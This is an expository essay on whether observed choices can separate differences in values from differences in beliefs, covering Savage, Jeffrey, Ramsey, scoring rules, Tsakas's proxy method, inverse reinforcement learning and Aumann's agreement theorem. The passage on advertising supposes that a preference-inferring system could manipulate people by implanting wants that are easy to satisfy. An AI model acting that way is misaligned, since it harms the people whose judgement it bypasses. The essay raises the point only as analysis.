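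Traders routinely use this kind of rescaling. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a market crash is 2 percent, but a contract that pays a dollar in a crash sells for 5 cents because people need money more in a crash. Ignoring interest, traders would call 5 percent the "risk-neutral" probability of a crash. They know that this number reflects both the forecast and the greater need for money, but someone who saw only the price might mistake it for a forecast.

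New evidence doesn't always show whether two agents differ in values or in beliefs. Suppose Iris and Karl hear a forecast of rain from a service that is three times as likely to predict rain when rain is coming as when it isn't. Iris's credence rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Karl's from 2/3 to 6/7. Both will now risk up to $6 to win $1, so their bets still match. A long weather record might separate them. If it rained on half of all days for several years, Karl would presumably come to expect rain half the time and bet less on it, while Iris would bet as before. But if Karl were so sure of his 2/3 that no record could change it, he would go on betting just like Iris, so we have to assume something about how Karl learns to tell them apart.

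### How Savage obtained a single set of probabilities

In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory that seems to avoid the problem. If someone would rather get a prize if event E happens than the same prize if event F happens, Savage counts them as considering E more likely. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits all these comparisons.

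The method needs a prize that is equally good whichever event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of packing for a trip with friends when you can afford only one of a bathing suit and a tennis racquet. A bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so "I have a bathing suit" can't be a prize in Savage's sense, though "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can.

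Money may not be a safer prize either, as Iris shows. Her bets satisfy all the axioms, and Savage's method gives her a credence of 2/3 in rain, when she actually thinks the chance is 1/2. His probabilities are unique only if we describe her with a utility function that is the same in every state. Her bets fit such a description, but her actual utility differs between states. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the axioms don't imply that a person's actual utility is state-independent. Choices between bets therefore can't test whether the probabilities Savage's method assigns to people are what they believe.

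This affects real surveys. Democrats and Republicans often give very different probabilities for the result of an election, even when researchers pay them for accuracy. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that their actual beliefs may be much closer. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both think the Democratic candidate has a 50 percent chance, and each would enjoy the prize money twice as much if their own side won. Under a payment scheme that would make honest reporting best for someone like Karl, the Democrat does best to report 67 percent and the Republican 33 percent. The survey would show a 34-point gap between two people who agree. If each instead valued the money more when their own side lost, the Democrat would report too low a probability and the Republican too high a one.

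### The husband and the operation

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published (*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). Aumann's example was a man whose wife faces an operation she may not survive. If we ask the husband to bet on the outcome, his bets may reflect both how likely he thinks she is to survive and how much money would mean to him if she died.

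In Baccelli's version of the case, the husband is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know his opinion before she agrees to the operation. She asks a decision theorist to work out his opinion from his bets. If she lives, x pounds are worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways he might react to her death.

| If she dies, the husband becomes | Worth of x pounds to him then | His credence that she will live | What his bets suggest |
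|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | It depends on the size of the bet |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same whatever x is | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She has a 2/3 chance of living |

The problem with the cautious husband appears when he compares two bets. One pays if his wife dies, and the other pays if she lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up. He gives these events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With a £9 prize, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9 to him, but with a £100 prize, they are worth 5 and 10. So he seems to think her death is the more likely event when the prize is small and the less likely when it is large.

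The cautious and ascetic husbands each violate one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist would know that something was wrong. The devastated and downhearted husbands are more troubling because they satisfy every axiom. The downhearted husband's numbers are the same as Iris's, with survival in place of rain. His wife would conclude that an expert gives her a 2/3 chance of survival when he thinks her chance is 1/2.

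Savage replied that the example described the prizes wrongly. The husband is choosing between prizes such as "£50 and my wife has lived" and "£50 and my wife has died", not between sums of money. Once we describe the prizes this way, nobody can object that the same prize is worth more in one state than in the other.

This makes the theory consistent, but Savage's method requires that any prize could come with any state, so the husband must have preferences about receiving "£50 and my wife has lived" in the event that the operation kills her. Nobody can offer him such a bet, and it isn't clear what he would be imagining if he tried to answer. Without such combinations, though, no prize is available in both states, and the method has nothing to compare. Baccelli also objects that the reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the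 worth of money depends on a person's health.

One could defend Savage by saying that his probabilities still predict every bet the husband will make, and Baccelli accepts that they do in ordinary cases. That is enough for a bookmaker, but not for the wife, who wants to know her chances.

### A second kind of freedom

Savage's theory assigns probabilities to events and utilities to prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead assigned both to every proposition, including "it will rain" and "I will take the umbrella". In his theory, a proposition's utility is its news value, or how pleased or disappointed you would be to learn that it was true. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) discusses when probabilities and utilities can represent preferences between propositions, and how far those preferences determine them. The preferences don't uniquely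 determine either the probabilities or the utilities.

Write P(X) for the credence in a proposition X and V(X) for its news value, on a scale where learning something you already knew has value 0. For a suitable number λ, these replacements represent the same preferences:

$$P_\lambda(X)=P(X)\,\bigl(1+\lambda V(X)\bigr),\qquad V_\lambda(X)=\frac{V(X)}{1+\lambda V(X)}$$

We can also multiply all the new values by any positive constant. The new credences still add up to 1, because the average news value is 0. The ranking of propositions stays the same, because V/(1 + λV) rises whenever V does. λ can be any number that keeps 1 + λV positive for every proposition.

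Suppose Maya is wondering whether to hold a party outdoors, and she considers all four combinations of venue and weather equally likely. The last two columns of the table show what happens when λ is 1.

| | Credence | News value | New credence | New news value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors and dry | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.47 |
| Outdoors and wet | 0.25 | −0.7 | 0.075 | −2.33 |
| Indoors and dry | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
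| Indoors and wet | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.25 |

In the original description, an outdoor party has a news value of 0.1 and an indoor one −0.1. In the new description, the values are about 0.09 and −0.11, so Maya still prefers to be outdoors. But her credences are now very odd, because she gives dry weather an 86 percent chance if the party is outdoors and only 56 percent if it is indoors, as if the party's location affected the weather. A wet outdoor party is also more than three times as bad as before, which exactly offsets her new optimism about the weather.

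Maya's preferences fit both descriptions. We could sensibly reject the second because she surely doesn't think her choice of venue is a sign of good weather, but doing so relies on an assumption about her beliefs.

We can picture each proposition as an arrow with horizontal length P and height P × V, so that its slope is the news value. If two propositions can't both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. Maya prefers whichever proposition has the arrow with the greater slope. Tilting the axes within certain limits changes the arrows' horizontal lengths and heights but not the order of their slopes, so her preferences stay the same. On this view, how a preference divides into a probability and a value depends on the choice of axes, just as how a journey divides into miles north and miles east depends on which direction we call north.

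Some people go further and treat probability itself as a measure of how much an agent cares about each possible world. On this view, an agent with a high credence in rain gives great weight to what happens in rainy worlds, but doesn't thereby expect rain. This is a coherent way to describe a decision-maker, but the mathematics doesn't prove that it is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that an agent can be described as having certain probabilities and utilities without actually having them. Maya can also have a definite opinion about the weather even if her preferences don't reveal it.

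Jeffrey's theory still leaves much less freedom than the bets on rain did. Iris's bets fit any credence between 0 and 1, but Maya's credence in dry weather must lie between about 25 and 82 percent. This is because Maya also ranks things she can't choose, such as a wet day against a dry one, whereas Iris's bets never showed how she felt about the weather. This extra information leaves λ as the only free number apart from the scale of the values. If there were no limit to either how good or how bad propositions could be, λ would have to be 0 and that freedom would disappear. Joyce later showed that adding judgements about which propositions are more likely can also remove it, but those judgements go beyond preferences. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the remaining freedom as a formal version of an older philosophical problem, that a person's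 observed behaviour doesn't settle what they believe and want.

### Agents who may be irrational

Iris, the husband and Maya all maximise expected utility. But real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, so an observer who wants to learn their values must also work out how well they pursue those values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder this makes the problem.

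Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward function R and a planner p that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes, including false beliefs. They assume that the observer sees only the policy p(R) but knows it perfectly, even for situations that haven't come up, so no further observation could help.

Suppose we know everything that Ruth, the doctor who prescribed penicillin, would ever do. Here are four explanations of her behaviour:

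- She wants her patients to live, and she usually chooses well.
- She wants nothing, and would behave in this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she does perform, each for its own sake.
- She wants her patients to die, and she is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually saves them.

The last three are absurd, but they fit as well as the first. Any reward function fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and outputs Ruth's policy. The third explanation uses a perfectly rational planner, so even assuming Ruth is rational wouldn't exclude it.

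These explanations have very different consequences for anyone who tries to help Ruth. Suppose a robot can't tell whether her reward function is R or the opposite of R. If it is R, the robot's regret is the difference in R between the best policy and its own, and if it is the opposite, the regret is the difference in R between its own policy and the worst one. The two regrets always add up to the full range from best to worst, so under one of the two reward functions the robot loses at least half of the most it could lose. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues that gives this limit for any robot that knows nothing about the true reward.

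### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits Ruth's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, since running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Absurd explanations such as "she wants nothing and does this" add only a few instructions to that program, so they are close to the shortest possible.

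The explanation in which Ruth wants the opposite is nearly as short as the sensible one, because it differs only in reversing the sign twice, once in the reward and once in the planner. Engineers do something like this when they describe a machine as minimising costs instead of maximising rewards. We can tell which description expresses a want and which a dislike because we know what the words mean, but a program that compares the lengths of descriptions has no access to those meanings.

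An explanation that is close to the shortest can still be much less likely than the shortest one. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra binary digit in a description halves its probability, so an explanation that is 20 digits longer is about a million times less likely. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, it might still be far more likely than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much longer than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

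One argument is that a sensible account of someone must identify exactly where they go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To infer a person's values, we have to decide how much of each price was a mistake, and we can't work that out from the prices alone. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change their mind about whether a choice was rational. Philosophers have looked for a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes for a very long time without success. The conjecture that no such rule exists is plausible, but the long failure to find one is only modest evidence for it.

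Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the explanation "she wants nothing and does this" still scores well if we also count how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the simplest absurd explanations, but we can then split Ruth's life into two kinds of situation and use a different absurd explanation for each.

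### What goals and beliefs still predict

It can still be useful to explain people by their goals and beliefs. Suppose a neighbour turns left at the church every morning to get to the bakery, and one day the road is closed. We can predict that she will take another route if we think she wants bread and knows the streets, but not if we have learned only her routine. Any routine can be explained by some goal, but preferring simple goals and beliefs leads to different predictions from preferring simple routines. The predictions based on goals and beliefs are often better when people face something new and have time to think.

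That is a good reply to the claim that talk of goals is empty, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A neighbour who hates bread and always does the opposite of what she wants would take the same detour. Good predictions support the combination of planner, beliefs and values, but they don't show how to separate them.

If we assume people are roughly rational, simplicity becomes more useful, though it can still mislead. Karl's explanation of the rain bets is simpler than Iris's because it assumes every dollar matters equally, so if we saw only the bets, we would get Iris wrong. Suppose we then learn that she also saves in summer and buys insurance against wet weekends. "Money matters more to her when she earns less" explains all these choices, while a Karl-like explanation needs a separate odd belief for each one. The simpler explanation of all her choices would then be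 the true one, but in other cases it may not be.

### Assumptions that narrow the field

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which wants are likely. A few of them might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

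A common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the softmax rule. This excludes a Ruth who wants her patients dead, but it treats mistakes as random, and many aren't. If someone who wants to quit smoking lights a cigarette every morning, an observer who expects only random errors will grow more confident that they want to smoke. Researchers have had some success modelling particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and inferring them along with the person's preferences. But this works only for weaknesses the researchers have thought of, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with great confidence.

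Advertising shows why the assumptions matter. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a naive system will conclude that they like it, but the advert may instead have bypassed their judgement. A system that can't tell these explanations apart has an incentive to manipulate people, because it can score well by giving them wants that are easy to satisfy.

Watching people in more varied situations can help separate their values from their beliefs, but we still have to make assumptions about both. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls after Bob has been betting confidently. She can lose only if he has four tens. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Her values and beliefs are opposite in the two explanations, but the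 call is the same. If we later saw her play a hand when she knew Bob's cards, we could probably tell which explanation was true, but only by assuming that she knew what a losing hand was and that she wanted the same thing in both games.

How much a complete record leaves open therefore depends on what we assume about the agent.

| What we assume | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The agent maximises expected utility, and each prize is worth the same in every state | Only the scale and zero point of the utilities |
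| The agent maximises expected utility, but a prize may be worth more in some states | Almost all of the credences, and utilities that compensate for them |
| The agent ranks all propositions as news, in the way Jeffrey's theory requires | One number, λ, within limits, and the scale of the utilities |
| Nothing about how the agent turns wants into actions | The whole reward function |

Even in the second case, choices reveal something about beliefs. If the husband cares at all how much money he would receive if his wife died, he must think her death is possible. If two people who maximise expected utility accept different bets, they must differ in their values or their beliefs, although people who accept the same bets may differ in both.

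Rough knowledge of someone's values also gives rough knowledge of their beliefs. Suppose the husband's bets suggest a 2/3 chance that his wife will live, and she is sure that after her death money would be worth at least a third as much to him as it is now, and at most the same. His real credence that she will live must then be between 40 and 67 percent. If she wants the operation only when her chance is better than even, she needs to know whether money would still be worth more than half as much to him after her death, and she can't learn that from his bets on the operation.

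## Methods for separating a value gap from a belief gap

The wife couldn't learn her chances from her husband's bets alone, because they reflected both his beliefs and his values. To separate the two, we have to add something to the choices we observe, such as a different kind of gamble, a change of surroundings, new evidence or a direct question. Each addition requires an assumption. Even if we knew two people's credences and values exactly, we might not be able to say which caused their disagreement.

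### Swapping beliefs and values

Anna and Ben sit on a town council that must decide whether to build a flood wall. Anna thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the town will flood without one, and Ben puts the chance at 0.12. Anna counts the damage from a flood as 100 and Ben counts it as 70, in the same units as the cost of the wall. If the wall would prevent all the damage, Anna will pay up to 0.2 × 100 = 20 for it, and Ben will pay up to 0.12 × 70 = 8.4.

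The swap test is to work out what Anna and Ben would each choose with the other's beliefs, and then with the other's values. Ben would pay up to 14 with Anna's credence, and up to 12 with her view of the damage.

| Cost of the wall | Ben with Anna's beliefs | Ben with Anna's values | Ben with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Build | Build | Build |
| 13 | Build | Don't build | Build |
| 15 | Don't build | Don't build | Build |

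If the wall costs 10, swapping either Ben's beliefs or his values changes his choice, so either could explain it. If it costs 15, his choice changes only when we swap both. For just one of the two swaps to change his choice, the wall must cost between 12 and 14.

The result also depends on whose mind we imagine changing. If the wall costs 10, Anna would still build it with either Ben's beliefs or his values, but not with both. If it costs 15, either one would stop her.

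A disagreement may therefore have no single cause. Dividing it into a part due to values and a part due to beliefs doesn't work well either, because the sizes of the parts depend on which we change first. Suppose Anna would pay 11.6 more than Ben. Her beliefs account for 5.6 of this if we give them to Ben before her values, but 8 if we give them to him after. We could average the two figures, but the average wouldn't isolate the contribution of beliefs, because their effect depends on values, just as the effect of a field's length on its area depends on its width.

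The test assumes that we know each person's credence and values separately, and that the values contain no hidden beliefs. Ben, for example, may count the damage as 70 only because he expects insurers to pay for the rest. In that case Anna should ask to see the insurance policies instead of discussing how much floods matter.

### Gambles on events nobody cares about

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure both quantities in "Truth and Probability", which appeared in 1931, after his death. His method needs what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to how good any outcome is. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is a good candidate. "Puppies spread disease" isn't, because it affects how much you would like to own a puppy. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs the procedure roughly as follows:

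1. Find a neutral proposition that the person considers as likely as not. If she prefers a bicycle to a radio, but doesn't mind whether heads brings the bicycle and tails the radio or the other way round, she must give heads a credence of 1/2.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D.
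3. Repeat this until every outcome has a place on a scale.
4. To find her credence in some other event, choose an outcome X in which it happens and an outcome Z in which it doesn't. Then find an outcome Y that she would accept for certain in exchange for the gamble "X if it happens, Z if not".

Her credence in the event is then

$$\frac{u(Y)-u(Z)}{u(X)-u(Z)}$$

The event in the last step needn't be neutral, because X and Z already specify whether it happens.

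This method would separate Iris, the ice-cream seller, from Karl, who accepted all the same bets on rain. Suppose a coin could decide tomorrow's weather, with heads bringing rain and tails a dry day. One package pays $10 on heads, and the other pays $20 on tails. Iris is indifferent between them, because a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. Karl takes the second package. Once we know this about Iris, we can infer from her ordinary bets that her credence in rain is 1/2.

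An experimenter can't actually offer people outcomes such as rain. Ramsey imagined persuading people that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty", but anyone who believed that would presumably revise their other beliefs too, including those about the weather. Elliott mentions Richard Bradley's suggestion of asking people to choose as if the options were real. The method then depends on hypothetical choices, and on people coming close to maximising expected utility when they think carefully. Ramsey knew this theory of choice wasn't strictly true, but he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still useful.

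The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel doubted that neutral propositions exist. You may not care whether Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head, but you would if you had bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey meant us to compare worlds that differ only in the number of hairs, with every payment the same. Elliott thinks the more serious problem is that Ramsey's definition assumes that all facts are built from independent atomic ones, which few philosophers now accept. Elliott also proves new versions of Ramsey's result that don't need neutral propositions. In practice a coin is usually neutral enough, and the impossible gambles are a bigger obstacle.

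### Paying people for accurate probabilities

It is much easier to ask people for their credences and pay them for accuracy, using a formula called a scoring rule. Under one version of the quadratic rule, if Anna reports a probability r of a flood, she receives 100(1 − (1 − r)²) pounds if there is a flood and 100(1 − r²) if there isn't. If her real credence is p and every pound is worth the same to her, a false report costs her 100(r − p)² pounds on average, so she does best to report p.

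But as with the Democrats and Republicans, a stake in the event changes the best report. If a pound is worth k times as much to Anna after a flood as it is otherwise, she should choose r so that

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If Anna's house is by the river and her k is 3, she should report 43 percent, although her credence is 20 percent. Ben lives on a hill, so his k is 1 and he reports his actual credence, 12 percent. The survey would show a gap of 31 percentage points between two people whose credences differ by 8.

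Other payment schemes have the same weakness. Some pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the effect of risk aversion. But Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, notes that under almost every standard scheme, reporting a probability amounts to choosing a bet, so the schemes can't reveal more than bets do. They work when people have no stake in the event, but a researcher may not know about a stake. For example, a property investor who forecasts house prices may own houses that the researcher doesn't know about.

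### Asking about a proxy event

Tsakas's solution is to ask about a different event, called a proxy, in which the person has no stake once the original question is settled. For example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered. He enters a trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of getting a promising drug rather than a placebo, and nobody tells her which he received.

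We ask her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. We can pay her for accuracy with a scoring rule, because each question fixes his health, and she doesn't care which treatment he had once she knows the result.

Suppose she answers 80 percent and 40 percent. Let q be her credence that he will recover, before she knows which treatment he got. Her answers must average out to the known 50 percent:

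$$0.8q+0.4(1-q)=0.5,\quad\text{so}\quad q=0.25$$

We can now fill in all four combinations.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he had the placebo, she gives him a chance of 0.05/0.50, or 10 percent. A placebo shouldn't change her opinion, so she would also give him 10 percent if there were no trial.

Once we know her credence, we can work out her values from ordinary choices. An earlier paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), gives an example in which the wife would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, this would mean she gave him a 90 percent chance of recovery. Since she gives him only a 10 percent chance, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. That number is extreme,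 but it shows how badly the usual assumption that a dollar is worth the same in both cases can fail.

The method works only if four things are true. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she must not care which treatment he had, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. The placebo must leave her opinion unchanged, so the husband should not know he is in a trial. She must believe the 50 percent figure. And she must think the drug makes some difference, or her two answers will be the same and q could take any value. We can check only the last condition from her answers.

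If the drug hardly helps, small errors in her answers cause large errors in the calculated credence. If she thinks the drug raises his chance of recovery from 10 to 12 percent, her exact answers would be 54.5 and 49.4 percent. Rounding them to 55 and 49 would change the calculated credence from 10 to 15 percent.

Researchers can choose another proxy if the first is unsuitable. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry, or a favourable diagnosis that may have come from an expert or a charlatan. If researchers use the diagnosis, they need to tell the wife that half of the favourable diagnoses came from experts. If they say only that half of the doctors are experts, the chance that a favourable diagnosis came from one will depend on how likely she thinks her husband is to recover, which the researchers don't know. For example, suppose charlatans give good news half the time, while experts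 give it 80 percent of the time if the patient will recover and 20 percent of the time if he won't. A wife who gives her husband a 10 percent chance of recovery will then think that a favourable diagnosis has only a 34 percent chance of coming from an expert.

The town council could do the same with Anna. It could toss a coin to decide whether to dredge the river, keep the result secret, and ask her how likely the dredging would be given a flood and given no flood. This assumes she handles conditional probabilities correctly, which many people don't. Tsakas proposes measuring each person's typical errors on problems with known answers and correcting for them.

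### Watching the same agent in different surroundings

Some agents, such as mice, can't answer questions about their values. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning instead infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity they can't. No experiment can determine the scale or zero point of the rewards, or rule out the possibility that the agent has no preferences. But if two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, an experimenter can look for that environment.

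Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to water and water to an empty room. We can use lotteries to find where water lies between the other two. We set the value of the empty room at 0 and cheese at 1, then offer the mouse two doors. One leads to water, and the other leads to cheese with probability one half and to the empty room otherwise. If the mouse chooses water, then water's value is more than 0.5, so we raise the probability of cheese to three in four and repeat. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate water's value to within a thousandth.

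Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small number of experiments to learn everything that behaviour can reveal about the rewards. If only certain environments are available, the experimenter can do nearly as well as possible by choosing, at each step, the one expected to rule out the most possible rewards.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose partly at random, according to the softmax rule. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function contains nk numbers. The agent's behaviour supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities of its actions in each situation add up to 1. So n numbers remain unknown, however long we watch, and we can't tell whether the agent values an action itself or what it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that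 also watching the agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine the rewards up to a constant.

A commuter, for example, can walk to work along a street or through a park with a bakery in it. Let D be how much more she enjoys the park itself, F the worth of finding the bakery open, and b the chance that it is. With a softmax temperature of 1, the logarithm of her odds of choosing the park is D + bF. The bakery is open on 90 percent of weekdays and 50 percent of Saturdays. She takes the park on 88 percent of weekdays and 77 percent of Saturdays, which correspond to log odds of 2 and 1.2:

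$$D+0.9F=2,\qquad D+0.5F=1.2$$

So F is 2 and D is 0.2, meaning that she slightly prefers the park and goes there mainly for the bakery.

This calculation assumes she knows the opening hours. If she thinks the bakery is open on 70 percent of Saturdays, the same behaviour gives an F of 4 and a D of −1.6, so she dislikes the park. Both papers assume that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent plans correctly for it. Taking beliefs as given lets the observer identify values, but if the agent's beliefs are wrong, the observer will mistake a belief gap for a value gap.

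Combining observations of different people gives more variety. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing at least two experts in sufficiently different environments identifies their reward function. But the experts must have the same reward function, so we can't use this method on Anna and Ben when the question is whether their values differ. The paper also proves that the method can fail when the environment includes variables the agent can't control, such as the weather.

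### Giving both sides the same evidence

Even if Anna and Ben disagree about the wall because of their beliefs, they may still disagree after reading the same reports. So we can't safely infer from their continued disagreement that their values differ.

Suppose the wall costs 15 and a report convinces them both that a flood is nearly certain. Both will now build, so their choices won't reveal that Anna still counts the damage as 100 and Ben as 70. To detect this difference, we need evidence that makes their credences equal and a wall priced between the most that each would pay. If a long record of the river persuades them both that the chance of a flood is 0.15, Anna will pay up to 15 and Ben up to 10.5. They will agree about a wall that costs 8 or 18, but if it costs 12, only Anna will build, and the disagreement will be due to their values.

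Now suppose they read everything and their credences still differ. Aumann's agreement theorem, from 1976, seems to say that this can't happen between reasonable people. It has three premises:

- They started with the same credences.
- Each has updated those credences correctly, by Bayes' rule, on whatever they have learned.
- Their current credences in the disputed event are common knowledge: each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

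It follows that their current credences in the event are equal, even if they have seen different evidence. Anna may have private information beyond what is common knowledge between them, but her credence must be a whatever that information is, or a wouldn't be common knowledge. If she knew only the shared facts, her credence would be an average of her credences in each of these cases, so it would also be a. By the same argument, Ben's credence given only the shared facts would be b. Since they started with the same credences, they would also agree if they knew only the shared facts, so a and b must be equal.

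So if Anna and Ben keep disagreeing about the chance of a flood, at least one premise is false, but none of the premises is about values. They may have started with different credences, or one of them may reason badly. They may also never learn exactly what the other thinks, as happened to Nadia and Tom when Tom had a reason to exaggerate.

The same evidence can even push people's beliefs further apart. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can be rational if people make different assumptions about a source. Suppose an agency predicts a flood. Anna thinks the agency is three times as likely to predict a flood when one is coming as when one isn't, while Ben thinks it is three times as likely to do so when one isn't coming. Anna's credence in a flood rises from 20 to 43 percent, and Ben's falls from 12 to 4. The gap grows from 8 points to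 39 without any difference in values playing a part. More flood predictions from the same agency would widen it further for a while.

Oktar and colleagues give the example of astronomers who disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre of the universe. Both sides expected the stars to look the same size all year. Those who chose the Earth thought the stars were close and always at the same distance, while those who chose the Sun thought the stars were too far away for the Earth's movement to matter. The astronomers could settle the argument by looking at Venus, but not by looking at more stars. For the same reason, Anna would do better to show Ben the agency's past record than its latest forecast.

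### Conditional questions and double crux

Anna could also ask Ben, "If you were sure the chance of a flood was 20 percent, would you build the wall?" This is half of the swap test, done as a conversation. For the other half, she would ask what he would do if he considered the damage as bad as she does.

It is better to ask each of them how likely a flood would have to be to justify building the wall. If the wall costs 10, Anna should answer 10 percent and Ben about 14 percent, because each should build when the probability of a flood times the damage, as they value it, exceeds the cost. These thresholds reflect their values and don't depend on how likely either of them thinks a flood is. If their thresholds matched, their disagreement about the wall would come entirely from their beliefs.

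In double crux, a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, each person looks for their own cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their view of the matter in dispute. The two then try to find a crux they share and investigate it together. When Anna and Ben disagree about building a wall that costs 10, the chance of a flood is a shared crux. If it turns out to be 18 percent, both will build, and if it is 8 percent, neither will. But if it is 12 percent, Anna will still build and Ben still won't, and they will have found a difference in values.

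A failed search doesn't show that the disagreement comes from values. If building costs 15, Ben would truthfully say that he still wouldn't build if Anna were right only about the chance of a flood, or only about the damage. He might conclude that neither belief matters, although adopting both would change his mind. People also find it hard to suppose one thing at a time. When Anna asks Ben to imagine a 20 percent chance of a flood, he may picture a wetter climate with deeper floods, and so change his estimate of the damage too.

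### Four things that can distort the answers

People may misstate their beliefs to influence the decision. If Ben doesn't want to pay for the wall, he may say the chance of a flood is 5 percent when he believes it is 12 percent. Under the scoring rule above, this lie costs him 49 pence on average, but it could save him hundreds of pounds in tax. The payment has to be large compared with what he could gain by influencing the decision, and town councils can rarely afford that. Another method is to ask him about a similar river in a town where he pays no tax. If he gives a much higher figure there and can't explain why, he may not have been honest about his own river.

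The comparison might also reveal motivated belief, where someone sincerely believes what they would like to be true. Tsakas (2022) shows how easily researchers could misdiagnose it. Suppose an expert who has seen all the wife's information gives her husband a 10 percent chance of recovery, but she reports 90 percent under a scoring rule. She may be deceiving herself, or she may agree with the expert and be responding sensibly to the payments, because money is worth much more to her if he recovers. A proxy could show which explanation is right.

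If her hopes have changed her credence, her disagreement with the expert is a belief gap that a value helped to produce. The swap test would still classify it correctly, because it uses people's current beliefs, whatever their source. The shared-evidence test is more likely to fail, because she might reject every new report. An observer who expected evidence to change her mind would then wrongly conclude that she and the expert agreed about the facts.

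Every method that uses words has trouble when people mean different things by the same word. Anna may call it a flood when water covers the road, and Ben only when it enters houses. Their credences of 0.2 and 0.12 could then both come from the same forecast, and so could their different estimates of the damage. They could avoid this by defining a flood as a particular reading on the river gauge. Vaguer subjects may have no such measure. Researchers sometimes compare people's concepts by asking how similar various pairs of things are and comparing the patterns of their answers. Oktar and colleagues warn that such measurements cover only part of what people think. For example, two people may agree that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about compulsory vaccination because only one of them trusts scientists.

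Finally, people may treat a moral claim as a factual claim. Suppose Anna is 95 percent sure that it would be wrong to leave the riverside streets unprotected, and Ben is 40 percent sure. Their disagreement would appear as a belief gap in a survey that recorded these numbers as credences, and as a value gap in one that measured how much each of them cared about those streets. Some philosophers hold that all disagreement is between beliefs, so that two people with different tastes disagree only if they have different beliefs about which taste is right.

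Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, argue against this view. They told 200 people about two friends who think a film and a restaurant would make equally good evenings out. Each friend arbitrarily settles on a different one and refuses to change. Of the people who understood the story, 80 percent said the friends disagreed. This is good evidence about how people use the word "disagree", and it means that asking two people whether they disagree can't establish whether their beliefs differ. It doesn't show whether moral claims are facts, but the swap test can leave that question open if we swap only empirical beliefs and count moral convictions as values.

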